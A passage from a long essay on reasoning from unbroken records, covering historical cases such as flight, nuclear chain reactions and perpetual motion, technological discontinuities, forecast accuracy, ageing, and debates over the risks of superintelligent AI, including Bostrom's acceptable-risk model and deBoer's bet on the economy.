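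She may not have been the first. In 2012 researchers reported rabies antibodies in six unvaccinated people among the 63 they tested in the Peruvian Amazon. Those six may have had infections that never made them seriously ill. If so, hospital records overstated how deadly the virus was, because they included only people sick enough to need a hospital.

Giese's survival disproved the claim that no unvaccinated person survives rabies once symptoms appear, but it hardly changed the next patient's prospects. The same could happen with ageing. If one person lived to 150, they would break Calment's record by 27 years, but a 90-year-old would still have little reason to expect to reach that age.

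### Heavier-than-air flight

By 1900 inventors had been trying to fly for centuries, but no one had made a controlled, sustained flight in a powered aeroplane. The American astronomer Simon Newcomb argued in *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901) that the wonders of the nineteenth century were no reason to expect "a wonder long sought and never found". He wrote that someone in 1801 picturing the century ahead would probably have included flying machines but not railways, steamships or telephones.

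Today in Science History's *Simon Newcomb Quotes* dates a second article to 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wright brothers flew. A version of it appears in Newcomb (1906), *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*. He proposed an "almost universal rule" that people never solve a problem that defeated their predecessors unless they discover something those predecessors had not conceived of. For flight, he suggested a material a hundred times as strong as steel together with a new form of force, or a way to reverse gravity. (His most quoted line, which calls flight "utterly impossible", has no known source, according to Today in Science History.)

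Newcomb also argued from physics that small machines fly more easily than large ones. Doubling every dimension of a flying machine makes it eight times as heavy but gives its wings only four times the area, so each square foot of wing must hold up twice the weight. He therefore expected a watchmaker to build the first successful machine, and expected it to carry nothing heavier than an insect.

The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion does not follow, because lift grows with the square of speed. The larger machine can support itself by flying about 41% faster. Newcomb knew that a fast enough aeroplane could carry any weight. He objected that its pilot could not slow down and land, and that any engine failure would be fatal.

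The engineer Octave Chanute had cited the same scaling law in 1894 and concluded only that inventors should build small machines. In the conclusion to *Progress in Flying Machines*, he divided flight into ten problems and assessed the progress on each. The lightest steam engines in use in 1890 weighed 60 pounds per horsepower, including the boiler. By 1894 Hiram Maxim had built one at 8 pounds per horsepower. Chanute estimated that an aeroplane could fly with an engine weighing up to 50 pounds per horsepower, so the power problem looked nearly solved. Nearly every practical failure had come from a loss of balance, and he recommended learning to balance in the wind before adding a motor.

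The Wright brothers made hundreds of glides in 1902, then added an engine that weighed about 15 pounds per horsepower, nearly twice as much as Hiram Maxim's. On 17 December 1903, their first flight covered about 120 feet in 12 seconds and their last that day covered 852 feet in 59 seconds, according to the National Park Service's *Wilbur and Orville Wright*. In 1911, Scientific American pointed out that a pilot had just flown from St. Louis to New York without any new force or material.

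Newcomb and Chanute had access to much the same history. Newcomb treated it as one long failure, while Chanute found that the failures had different causes and that inventors had already removed several of them. Even so, few people could have predicted who would succeed. The first issue of the journal *Flying*, from January 1901, opened with a picture of Samuel Langley, the favourite, according to the University of Houston. Langley's machine crashed into the Potomac twice in late 1903.

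### The nuclear chain reaction

By September 1933, no one had got more energy out of atomic nuclei than they had put in. That month Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine".

The physics blog Backreaction (2011) defends the remark as reasonable in context. Rutherford was discussing the work of John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, who had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. At 250,000 volts, only about one proton in a billion split a nucleus. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts, but accelerating a billion protons took 250 trillion, so the apparatus used about 15 million times as much energy as it released.

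Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read a newspaper report of the speech and soon thought of a way round this. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron the year before. If a neutron could split a nucleus, and the nucleus released two more neutrons, those could split two more nuclei, and so on, without anyone having to supply energy for each split. After 80 doublings there would be more than a trillion trillion splits, about as many as there are atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

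Europhysics News (2011) says that Rutherford was right about single reactions but that his conclusion does not hold for a chain reaction. Szilard looked for an element that would sustain a chain reaction but did not find one. In 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium after bombarding uranium with neutrons, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nuclei had split. A team in Chicago ran the first controlled chain reaction in December 1942.

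In 1933, the signs were mixed on whether people could release the atom's energy. Radium and the stars gave off enormous amounts of energy, and Rutherford understood better than anyone how much the atom held, according to Science News' *Atomic Anatomy*. H. G. Wells had already written a novel about atomic war, as New Zealand Geographic's *The importance of being Ernest* notes. But nobody knew how to release the energy, and there was no partial success to build on.

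Better evidence existed, but no one recognised it. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and probably split it, but thought they had made new, heavier elements. Natural chain reactions had also occurred in a uranium deposit at Oklo in Gabon about two billion years ago, but scientists didn't discover this until 1972.

A chain reaction also has a threshold, like the freezing of water in Hume's example. If each split causes an average of 0.9 more, the chain dies out after about ten splits. If the average is just above one, the chain keeps growing.

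### Perpetual motion

People have been designing machines meant to run forever and do useful work since at least the thirteenth century, when Villard de Honnecourt sketched a wheel with hinged mallets around its rim. None has worked. By 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences had seen so many proposals that it refused to examine any more.

The LessWrong commenter CronoDAS asked, in response to *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable*, whether people have any better reason to expect that nobody will build a perpetual motion machine than that nobody has built one. Another commenter answered that physics gives independent grounds for thinking such a machine impossible, so the past failures are not the main reason.

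A wheel like Villard's can't keep itself turning because every weight is back at its starting height after a full turn. Gravity has therefore given the falling weights exactly as much energy as the rising ones used up, so none is left to overcome friction or grind corn. The law of conservation of energy, which physicists established in the 1840s, extends this conclusion to every other design.

Around 1900, radium looked like an exception to the law of conservation of energy. It gave off heat year after year with no visible source, and Newcomb wrote that it came close to embodying perpetual motion. The heat turned out to come from a large but finite store of energy in radium's nuclei, so the law held. The search for the source also contributed to the physics that later made nuclear power possible.

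Believers in perpetual motion now cite Newcomb's mistake in their own defence. *Historical Perspective*, an essay on a website named after a wheel that Johann Bessler exhibited in the 1710s, retells how a distinguished scientist used the laws of physics to rule out flight. The story is a good reason to check an expert's argument. Checking shows that large aeroplanes can fly without violating the scaling law, but that Bessler's wheel could not do work for ever without violating conservation of energy.

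### How well the signs would have worked

This table gives a rough judgment of each case just before its outcome, using only what people knew at the time:

| Record | Example in nature | Known mechanism | Partial successes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, 1921 | Healthy people | Largely known | Dogs, a few patients | Fell in 1922 |
| Rabies, 2004 | Vaccinated survivors | A guess | None with this treatment | Fell, but seldom repeated |
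| Flight, 1903 | Birds | Largely known | Gliders, light engines | Fell within weeks |
| Nuclear power, 1933 | Stars, radium | Source known, method unknown | None recognised | Fell in 1942 |
| Perpetual motion | None | None | None | Still stands |

The signs clearly separate insulin and flight from perpetual motion. They work less well for rabies and nuclear power, which both looked unpromising shortly before their records were broken. A lack of signs is therefore fairly weak evidence that something will never happen. The case against perpetual motion is much stronger because a well-tested law rules it out.

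Even a respected theory can be wrong about a limit, though. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes how physicists took a 1957 theory to mean that no material could conduct electricity without resistance at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero. In 1987 researchers found a ceramic that did so at more than 90. The theory had described how known superconductors worked, and the ceramic worked differently. Conservation of energy, by contrast, applies to all materials.

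Hindsight also makes the signs look more reliable than they are. When another commenter on taw's post mentioned the many near misses before the Wright brothers flew, Yudkowsky replied that if someone created superintelligence tomorrow, people would find a pattern leading up to that too.

A fairer test includes records that have stood for a long time despite good signs, because such signs can show that something is possible without showing that it is close. In 1984 the American health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped that a vaccine against the AIDS virus would be ready for testing in about two years. A few infected people control the virus without drugs, and a trial in Thailand reported in 2009 that one vaccine had cut infections by 31%. More than 40 years after Heckler spoke, there is still no licensed vaccine. Nuclear fusion powers the sun, and people achieved it in uncontrolled form with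 the hydrogen bomb of 1952. It took another 70 years for a laboratory to get more energy from a fusion reaction than its lasers had delivered to the fuel.

### Sudden jumps in technology

Famous surprises are a biased sample, so researchers have tried to study technological change more systematically. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) collected 38 trends in about 21 areas, such as the height of the tallest building and the power of explosives. It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a measure stands at 600 and has been rising by two a year. If it reaches 800 five years later, it has made 100 years of progress in five, which is a 95-year jump.

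AI Impacts found a jump equal to at least ten years of progress in 20 of the 38 trends, and one of at least 100 years in 15. Many of the earlier trends were too irregular for a jump to mean much, but 12 trends (32%) had a jump of at least 100 years that clearly broke the pattern. Ten events accounted for all of these jumps. One was the development of the first nuclear weapons, a jump of about 7,000 years of progress in energy per weight of explosive.

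These percentages are too high for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends they thought likely to contain jumps. They treat their results as a loose upper limit and expect many small errors in the data. The choice of measure also matters. A commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* complained that people pick the measure and the period to fit the story they want to tell.

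Some well-known breakthroughs produced no jump. Penicillin did not cause a sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis, partly because doctors already had a drug that worked about as well, though it was much more unpleasant to take. Grace reports that features of products, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, while all other measures averaged 0.7. Death rates are in the second group, so even an important treatment for ageing might lower them only gradually.

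The clearest lesson about unbroken records comes from the speed of Atlantic crossings. Passenger ships had been getting slightly faster for about 80 years when, in 1919, two pilots made the first non-stop flight at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Someone who watched only the Atlantic record would have had no warning, but aeroplanes had been improving steadily since 1903 and had not yet been able to fly far enough to compete. Grace thinks people could have predicted the even larger jump from intercontinental missiles in 1957 by following how quickly rockets were improving.

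In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list to try to avoid choosing only likely jumps. He judged that 19 had probably advanced in a jump, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps big and guessed that about four, or 8% of the 50 technologies, would pass AI Impacts' strictest test. Excluding printing, the first big jump came an average of 88 years after the technology began, counting from 1750 for older technologies.

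Sempere relied mostly on Wikipedia articles and his own judgment, and he suspected that his interest in jumps made him see too many. A researcher from AI Impacts replied that their team had studied eight of the same technologies and confirmed jumps in three.

A more basic limitation is that both surveys cover only technologies that exist, so they don't measure how often a hoped-for invention never arrives.

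### How often forecast inventions arrive

Old lists of predictions include the ones that failed. In 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts rate each prediction on a five-point scale from "a truly remarkable prediction" to "what were they thinking?" About 45% counted as accurate, according to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016).

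The experts gave some of their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business. They rated human hibernation, which Kahn and Wiener had listed twice, among the worst. Muehlhauser argues that Kahn and Wiener expected 90% to 95% of the list to come true, so they were badly overconfident. But someone who had rejected the whole list because none of it had happened yet would have been wrong almost half the time.

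If every item had the same constant chance of arriving each year, 45% in 33 years would mean about 1.8% a year, close to the more optimistic of Davidson's two starting values, 1 in 50. That rate is probably too high for an ambitious medical goal, because Kahn and Wiener chose things they thought very likely, and some were new uses of existing inventions, such as lasers. Several forecasts were also so vague that the experts disagreed about whether they had come true.

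*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions by Americans with what happened later. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, and experts in the specific technology did no better than others. Forecasts that things would stay the same were about as accurate as forecasts of change. If the rule that nothing happens for the first time were a good guide, the forecasts of no change should have done much better. But the forecasts covered questions that someone had thought worth asking, and the rule would do better against ideas that nobody took seriously.

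### The signs applied to ageing

Slow ageing has better natural examples than nuclear power had in 1933. Bowhead whales, which are mammals like us, can live for more than 200 years. Records of over 3,000 captive naked mole-rats suggest that an adult's chance of dying stays at about 1 in 10,000 a day, however old it gets. Few of the animals in those records were very old, so the risk of death could still rise at later ages.

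A constant hazard does not guarantee a long life. A hazard of one in 10,000 a day is about 3.6% a year, slightly more than that of a typical 75-year-old in a rich country. Someone whose hazard stayed at that level would live another 27 years on average. To reach 150 or more, people would need a hazard that is low as well as constant, which would mean starting treatment before old age or reversing some of the damage.

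Newcomb argued that a bird does not prove that people can fly, because a flying machine has to carry a pilot as dead weight. A similar objection applies to whales as evidence that people can live longer. A whale's body is built for a long life from the start, whereas a treatment would have to work on human bodies that have already aged. The Wrights got round Newcomb's problem by not copying birds' flapping wings. Researchers may also find a method that no animal uses, but then the animals are weaker evidence that it will work.

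The mechanism of ageing is only partly known. Diabetic children lacked one substance, and doctors could tell within hours whether an injection had replaced it. Ageing, by contrast, seems to involve many kinds of damage, and nobody knows how much each contributes to the rising risk of death. Testing a treatment would also take years.

Ordinary laboratory mice usually live two or three years. The longest-lived laboratory mouse, which lacked a working receptor for growth hormone, died a week before its fifth birthday. It and the mice treated with rapamycin still aged, so these successes are only partial.

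Overall, the evidence looks more like the state of flight in the 1850s than the state of diabetes treatment in 1921. George Cayley had worked out the basic design of an aeroplane by 1799, and in 1853 one of his gliders carried a man across a valley. But no engine was light enough to keep such a machine in the air, and the Wrights did not fly for another 50 years. Someone in 1853 who expected people to fly eventually would have been right, but could not have known whether it would take 20 years or 100.

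The claim that everyone will die is much safer. Even hydras die at a low, steady rate in the laboratory. No known organism's risk of death keeps falling towards zero, and nobody has a treatment that would make it do so.

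## The argument applied to advanced AI

Some people expect superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to find the treatment for ageing that nobody has found so far. Others expect it to kill everyone. Nick Bostrom uses the record of deaths to argue that never building superintelligence would be deadly too, while people who doubt the danger point to a long record of false alarms.

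### "If nobody builds it, everyone dies"

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, and that governments should ban its development worldwide. Nick Bostrom replies in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that one could equally say that everyone dies if nobody builds it. "In fact, most people are already dead," he writes, and the rest of us will follow within a few decades. He thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient than like Russian roulette.

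His simplest model compares building it now with never building it. World life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, so he gives the average living person 40 more years without superintelligence. If it works, that person gets 1,400. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, building it lengthens the average remaining life whenever

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x must be below about 97%.

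The 40 years rest on a very long record of deaths. The 1,400 years rest on the death rate of today's 20-year-olds, which demographers know well, but nobody has ever kept that death rate into old age and nobody has built a superintelligence. Bostrom's model takes it for granted that a superintelligence that spares us will also stop us ageing. If it might instead leave people with their usual 40 years, the limit falls:

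| Chance that a safe superintelligence leads to 1,400-year lives | Highest acceptable risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| 100% | 97% |
| 10% | 77% |
| 1% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 3% |

A reader who takes past deaths as near-proof that ageing will never stop should therefore accept very little risk. But 1,400 years is such a large gain that even a 10% chance of it justifies accepting a high risk. Bostrom also considers a gain of 20 years, for which the highest acceptable risk is 33%.

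The highest acceptable risk also falls if people care less about the distant future. At Bostrom's standard discount rate of 3% a year, an average of 40 more years is worth about 18 years of life now, and an average of 1,400 more years is worth about 33. The limit therefore drops from 97% to 44%.

Developers could also wait while researchers make AI safer. Suppose this research cuts the risk of extinction by a tenth each year. On Bostrom's formula, waiting is worthwhile only while the risk is above about 19%, because below that another year of research would save fewer people than would die of ordinary causes in that time. If the risk starts at 50%, the best delay is about nine years.

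This part of the model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. To match an average of 40 remaining years, Bostrom assumes that a constant 2.5% of people die each year. He also says that 170,000 people die every day, which comes to less than 0.8% a year. The true rate is lower because the chance of dying rises with age and most people are still fairly young. At a death rate of 0.8%, it would be worth waiting until the risk from AI had fallen to about 6%.

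Bostrom's case for haste also assumes that nothing else will stop people dying. He points out that if we became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years without superintelligence, it might make sense to wait 50 years for safer AI, because most of us could expect to still be alive. He therefore relies on the record of past deaths only when predicting a world without superintelligence.

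### Future people and consent

Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist, and leaves future generations for later work. He says that the analysis does not by itself support any policy, and lists ways a pause could backfire, such as pushing research into secret military programmes. He recommends an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching advanced AI quickly and then being ready to pause briefly before deploying it widely.

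In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause". He thinks it lets Bostrom publish a case for rushing ahead while disowning the conclusion. The restriction is also surprising, since much of Bostrom's earlier work stressed the enormous number of people who could live in the future.

Including those people makes much less risk acceptable. Suppose the alternative to building superintelligence now is to wait until it is safe, by which time everyone now alive has died. Later generations would live for 1,400 years either way, unless building it now killed everyone. If 100 billion such people count equally with the 8.2 billion now alive, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to about 7%. With a trillion future people, it is below 1%. Some philosophers would reject this calculation because they think people who never exist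 have lost nothing.

Häggström also doubts that Bostrom has described what living people want. He suspects most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. Bostrom notes that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, so he values each extra year a little less than the one before. The adjustment could be much larger. With the same type of formula, someone who would gamble on a doubled lifespan only if the risk of death were below 10% would accept up to a 42% risk for 1,400 years. That is less than half of Bostrom's limit, but still far above what Häggström thinks people would tolerate.

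His last objection is that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone takes such a risk. Bostrom's comparison with surgery is weak here, because surgeons normally ask the patient first, and people disagree about whether to take this risk. Bostrom himself says that the old and the sick have more reason to hurry than the young and the healthy. If superintelligence would add 20 years to everyone's life, a person with ten years left would gain years on average if the risk of death was below 67%, but a person with 60 years left would gain only if it was below 25%.

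### Failed prophecies

People who doubt that AI will destroy humanity can also cite an unbroken record, since every prediction that the world was about to end has failed. The blog Cold Button Issues discusses Ryan Briggs's version of this argument. Briggs pointed out that many people have predicted that gods would end the world or completely transform it, and thought that warnings about superintelligence closely resembled these messianic prophecies.

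The blog's reply was that nobody could have survived to record a correct prediction of the end of the world. This is the anthropic shadow again, and a reader called Toby objected to it on much the same grounds as Teruji Thomas. If Thomas and Toby are right, humanity's survival is evidence against the old prophecies. But it is only weak evidence about AI, because the prophets were not describing a machine that anyone was trying to build.

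The resemblance may still be a reason for caution. Another reader suggested that AI could be a real danger that people misdescribe by fitting it into a familiar religious story, and Briggs came to like the idea. If so, the resemblance would cast doubt on the details of the warnings but not on the danger itself.

### Fears about coffee

Other sceptics point to past alarms about smaller dangers. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, has compared fears of AI doom to old fears about coffee, according to *The doomers were right* (algon33, 2025). People once warned that coffee would do great harm, but it turned out to be fine.

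On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander considers what a past false alarm could show about AI. It proves that an alarm can be false, but that refutes only someone who is certain of disaster. It could also remind people of many other false alarms, such as the panic over violent video games. But people have also worried too little about many dangers, including tobacco and leaded petrol. To use the false alarms as evidence, a sceptic would have to show that they are more common than neglected dangers, and Alexander doubts that anyone has done so.

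He also considers whether the coffee example is at least weak evidence, and concludes that this depends on how the sceptic found it. Suppose there have been 50 alarms in history. Even if each had only a 10% chance of being false, someone who went looking for a false one would have a 99% chance of finding it, so finding one is almost no evidence. If the sceptic had picked an alarm at random and it turned out to be false, that would be much better evidence, because a random alarm is nine times as likely to be false if 90% of alarms are false as if 10% are.

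Alexander admits that he once liked an argument of the same form from the other side. The computer scientist Stuart Russell often tells the story of Rutherford and Szilard to warn against calling superintelligence impossible. But the story is only one example of a physicist being wrong, so it proves as little as one harmless drink does.

Even coffee is a debatable example of a false alarm. As Alexander notes, kings and queens feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and people did organise revolutions in them. algon33 makes the same point about other supposedly foolish warnings. Machines did put textile workers out of work, and books did make people worse at memorising long poems. The people who gave these warnings often named a real effect but overestimated the harm or missed the benefits. Anyone estimating a base rate of false alarms has to decide how to count such cases.

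Successful warnings can also look false afterwards. An Astral Codex Ten reader mentions the hole in the ozone layer and the millennium bug, which people now cite as scares that came to nothing, although governments and companies spent heavily to prevent the damage.

The best defence of the coffee argument came from another reader, who proposed a narrower rule that most threats do not come true when the people announcing them gain from being believed. This is a better reference class than "things people once worried about", because its members share a feature that could explain why the warnings were false. The rule gives us a reason to discount an AI company's warnings if they also serve as advertising for its products. It gives us less reason to discount warnings from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent the technology and have no obvious product to sell. Nobody has counted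 how many such threats came true.

### Warnings that come too early

Alexander gives an example of how a run of false alarms can mislead. Someone takes increasing doses of a new drug. A friend warns that 100 mg may not be safe, then says the same about 250 mg and 500 mg, and each time nothing happens. The user stops listening, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

Laplace's rule would have encouraged the user, because it treats each dose as another trial of the same kind. Suppose instead that one of these four doses must be the first lethal one, and that each was equally likely at the start:

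| Dose | Chance of death by Laplace's rule | Chance of death if one of the four must be lethal |
|---|---|---|
| 100 mg | 50% | 25% |
| 250 mg | 33% | 33% |
| 500 mg | 25% | 50% |
| 1,000 mg | 20% | 100% |

The two columns use the same history but move in opposite directions. AI releases resemble the doses in that each generation is more capable than the last. If the danger comes from capability, the safe release of a weak system is little evidence that a much stronger one will be safe. But the right-hand column assumes that a lethal dose exists, and nobody knows whether there is a lethal level of AI capability.

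Alexander concludes that if something will happen eventually, an early warning that it may happen now does not count as a failed prediction. Some readers of Astral Codex Ten disagreed, and they have a point if the warning was confident. If one friend had said the 100 mg dose had a 90% chance of killing the user and another had said 10%, the user's survival would favour the second friend's estimate by nine to one. Failed warnings therefore count against people who were nearly sure of disaster by a certain date, but hardly at all against those who thought it unlikely at each step.

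### How well forecasters predicted AI

Forecasts about AI itself offer a more direct test of base rates. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, brought together 169 people between June and October 2022. Some were experts in fields such as AI and biosecurity. Others were superforecasters, who have proven records of accurate prediction and typically start from base rates and adjust them cautiously.

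By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. Both groups were badly surprised by AI, the superforecasters more so. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to what happened:

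| What AI had achieved by 2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| A gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The averages, which also appear in the Longterm Wiki, are 9.7% for superforecasters and 24.6% for experts. If the four questions were independent, the results would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. They are not independent, because faster AI progress in general would raise all four scores. The errors are therefore closer to one large mistake than to four, though both groups made it in the same direction.

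The institute published new forecasts on 2 June 2026, according to a copy of *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Several concern a test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The test measures how long a software task AI can complete 80% of the time, with length defined as the time a human expert would need. The survey started from a best result of 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. For eight-hour tasks, the median date was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among members of the public. This time the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts.

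By early December 2026, leading AI systems often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. "Often" is a looser standard than 80% of the time, but the forecasts for the end of the year still look too low, and the forecasts for eight-hour tasks were probably too slow.

The institute also asked when AI would outperform a highly skilled professional in every occupation that is not mainly physical. The median superforecaster gave this an 80% chance and expected it in 2047 if it happened this century. The median expert said 2050. It is too early to check these dates, and a system can pass hard tests long before it can do every part of a job. But forecasters who have repeatedly underestimated AI's test results may have put this milestone too late.

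Recent events sway forecasters strongly. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* tracks when several well-known forecasters expect artificial general intelligence. During 2025, all but one of those who changed their dates moved them later, but between January and April 2026, everyone who changed a date moved it earlier. People who weigh evidence well should not be able to predict which way they will next change their minds. Steady movement in one direction therefore suggests that forecasters are reacting too slowly, and a reversal may mean that they overreacted.

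Alexander is more worried about AI than most forecasters, but he still gives some weight to past experience. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), he defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. In a passage quoted by a reader of Astral Codex Ten, he gives some of his reasons for allowing that it could take much longer: he may be wrong about everything, and he wants to leave room for the outside view and the rule of thumb that "nothing ever happens".

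### deBoer's wager

In February 2026 Freddie deBoer, who had used the temporal Copernican principle against predictions of radical change, offered Alexander a $5,000 bet that the American economy would still be "normal" on 14 February 2029. In a passage Arnold Kling quotes in *AI and the Economy*, deBoer says he chose economic measures because nobody has defined AGI or the singularity scientifically, which lets people change the criteria afterwards.

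The offer lists 17 conditions, which zeshen, in *zeshen's shortform*, reproduces in full. deBoer wins only if all of them hold. For example, unemployment must be no higher than 18%, the S&P 500 share index must not have fallen by more than 60% or risen by more than 225%, and graduates must still earn at least 30% more than people who only finished high school. On the prediction site Manifold, traders bet on each condition separately. *Will the US economy still be normal* includes these estimates:

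| Condition | Chance that it holds |
|---|---|
| GDP is no more than 30% below or 35% above its February 2026 level | 86% |
| Jobs for software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers have fallen by no more than 45% in total | 85% |
| The top 1% receive less than 35% of income | 85% |
| Productivity has grown by no more than 8% in any year or 20% over three years | 78% |
| No official occupational category has lost half its jobs | 71% |

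These limits are very wide. GDP could grow by 10% a year for three years, several times its usual pace, without deBoer losing the bet. In a comment under Kling's post, someone who appears to be deBoer explains that unemployment had reached 15% only about five years earlier for reasons unrelated to AI, and that it was hard to set limits that another such disaster would not break.

Even so, the bet is risky for deBoer because all 17 conditions must hold. If each had an independent 97% chance of holding, he would win only about 60% of the time. In February 2026 traders gave him a 61% chance in Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?*, and Kling put it at about 60%. Multiplying just the five chances in the table gives 34%, so the traders must have expected the conditions to fail together, as they would if AI transformed the whole economy.

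The condition about occupations is the weakest. Several commenters pointed out that some official categories are tiny, and one named interpreters and translators as a likely casualty. So deBoer could lose because of one small occupation even if the rest of the economy stayed normal. He could also win with unemployment at 17%, which few people would call normal.

Alexander did not accept the terms. According to TBPN's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), he proposed ten years instead of three, and the two had not agreed on a bet. deBoer saw the counterproposal as a retreat from extravagant claims. He also recalled hearing a geneticist predict in 1998 that mapping the human genome would put doctors out of work within a decade.

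But Alexander's published forecasts are consistent with deBoer winning a three-year bet. Alexander expects a delay between the arrival of AI that could do most knowledge work and its use for even half of that work, and he gives only a 25% chance that the delay will be under three years. He also gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, so if the two are independent, the chance of AI being used that widely by 2030 is about 6%. A win for deBoer in 2029 would therefore be weak evidence against Alexander's view. Kling thought that deBoer would probably win, but that many or all of deBoer's conditions would fail within six or eight years.

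deBoer's historical case is that the internet and the smartphone changed daily life without much changing economic growth. That is a reasonable base rate for new communication technologies. It is less clearly relevant to a technology that could do the work of the people who use it, which neither the internet nor the smartphone could.

Other people have since agreed on a bet with a longer horizon. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives the terms, which the economist Benjamin Moll put together in August. One side staked $60,000 that American GDP per person will grow by at least 15% in a single year, measured from its previous peak, by the end of 2033. Of that, $10,000 came from William MacAskill, who had argued that we are probably not living at the most influential time in history. Moll and one other person staked $240,000 against it. At those odds, the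 bet favours MacAskill's side if the chance of such growth is above 20%, so he can take it while thinking the growth probably won't happen.

Growth that fast would have some precedent. A commenter on deBoer's offer says American GDP grew 18.9% in 1942, when the country was mobilising for the Second World War. American growth has not come close to that in peacetime since, and the two sides disagree about whether AI could have as large an effect as that mobilisation.
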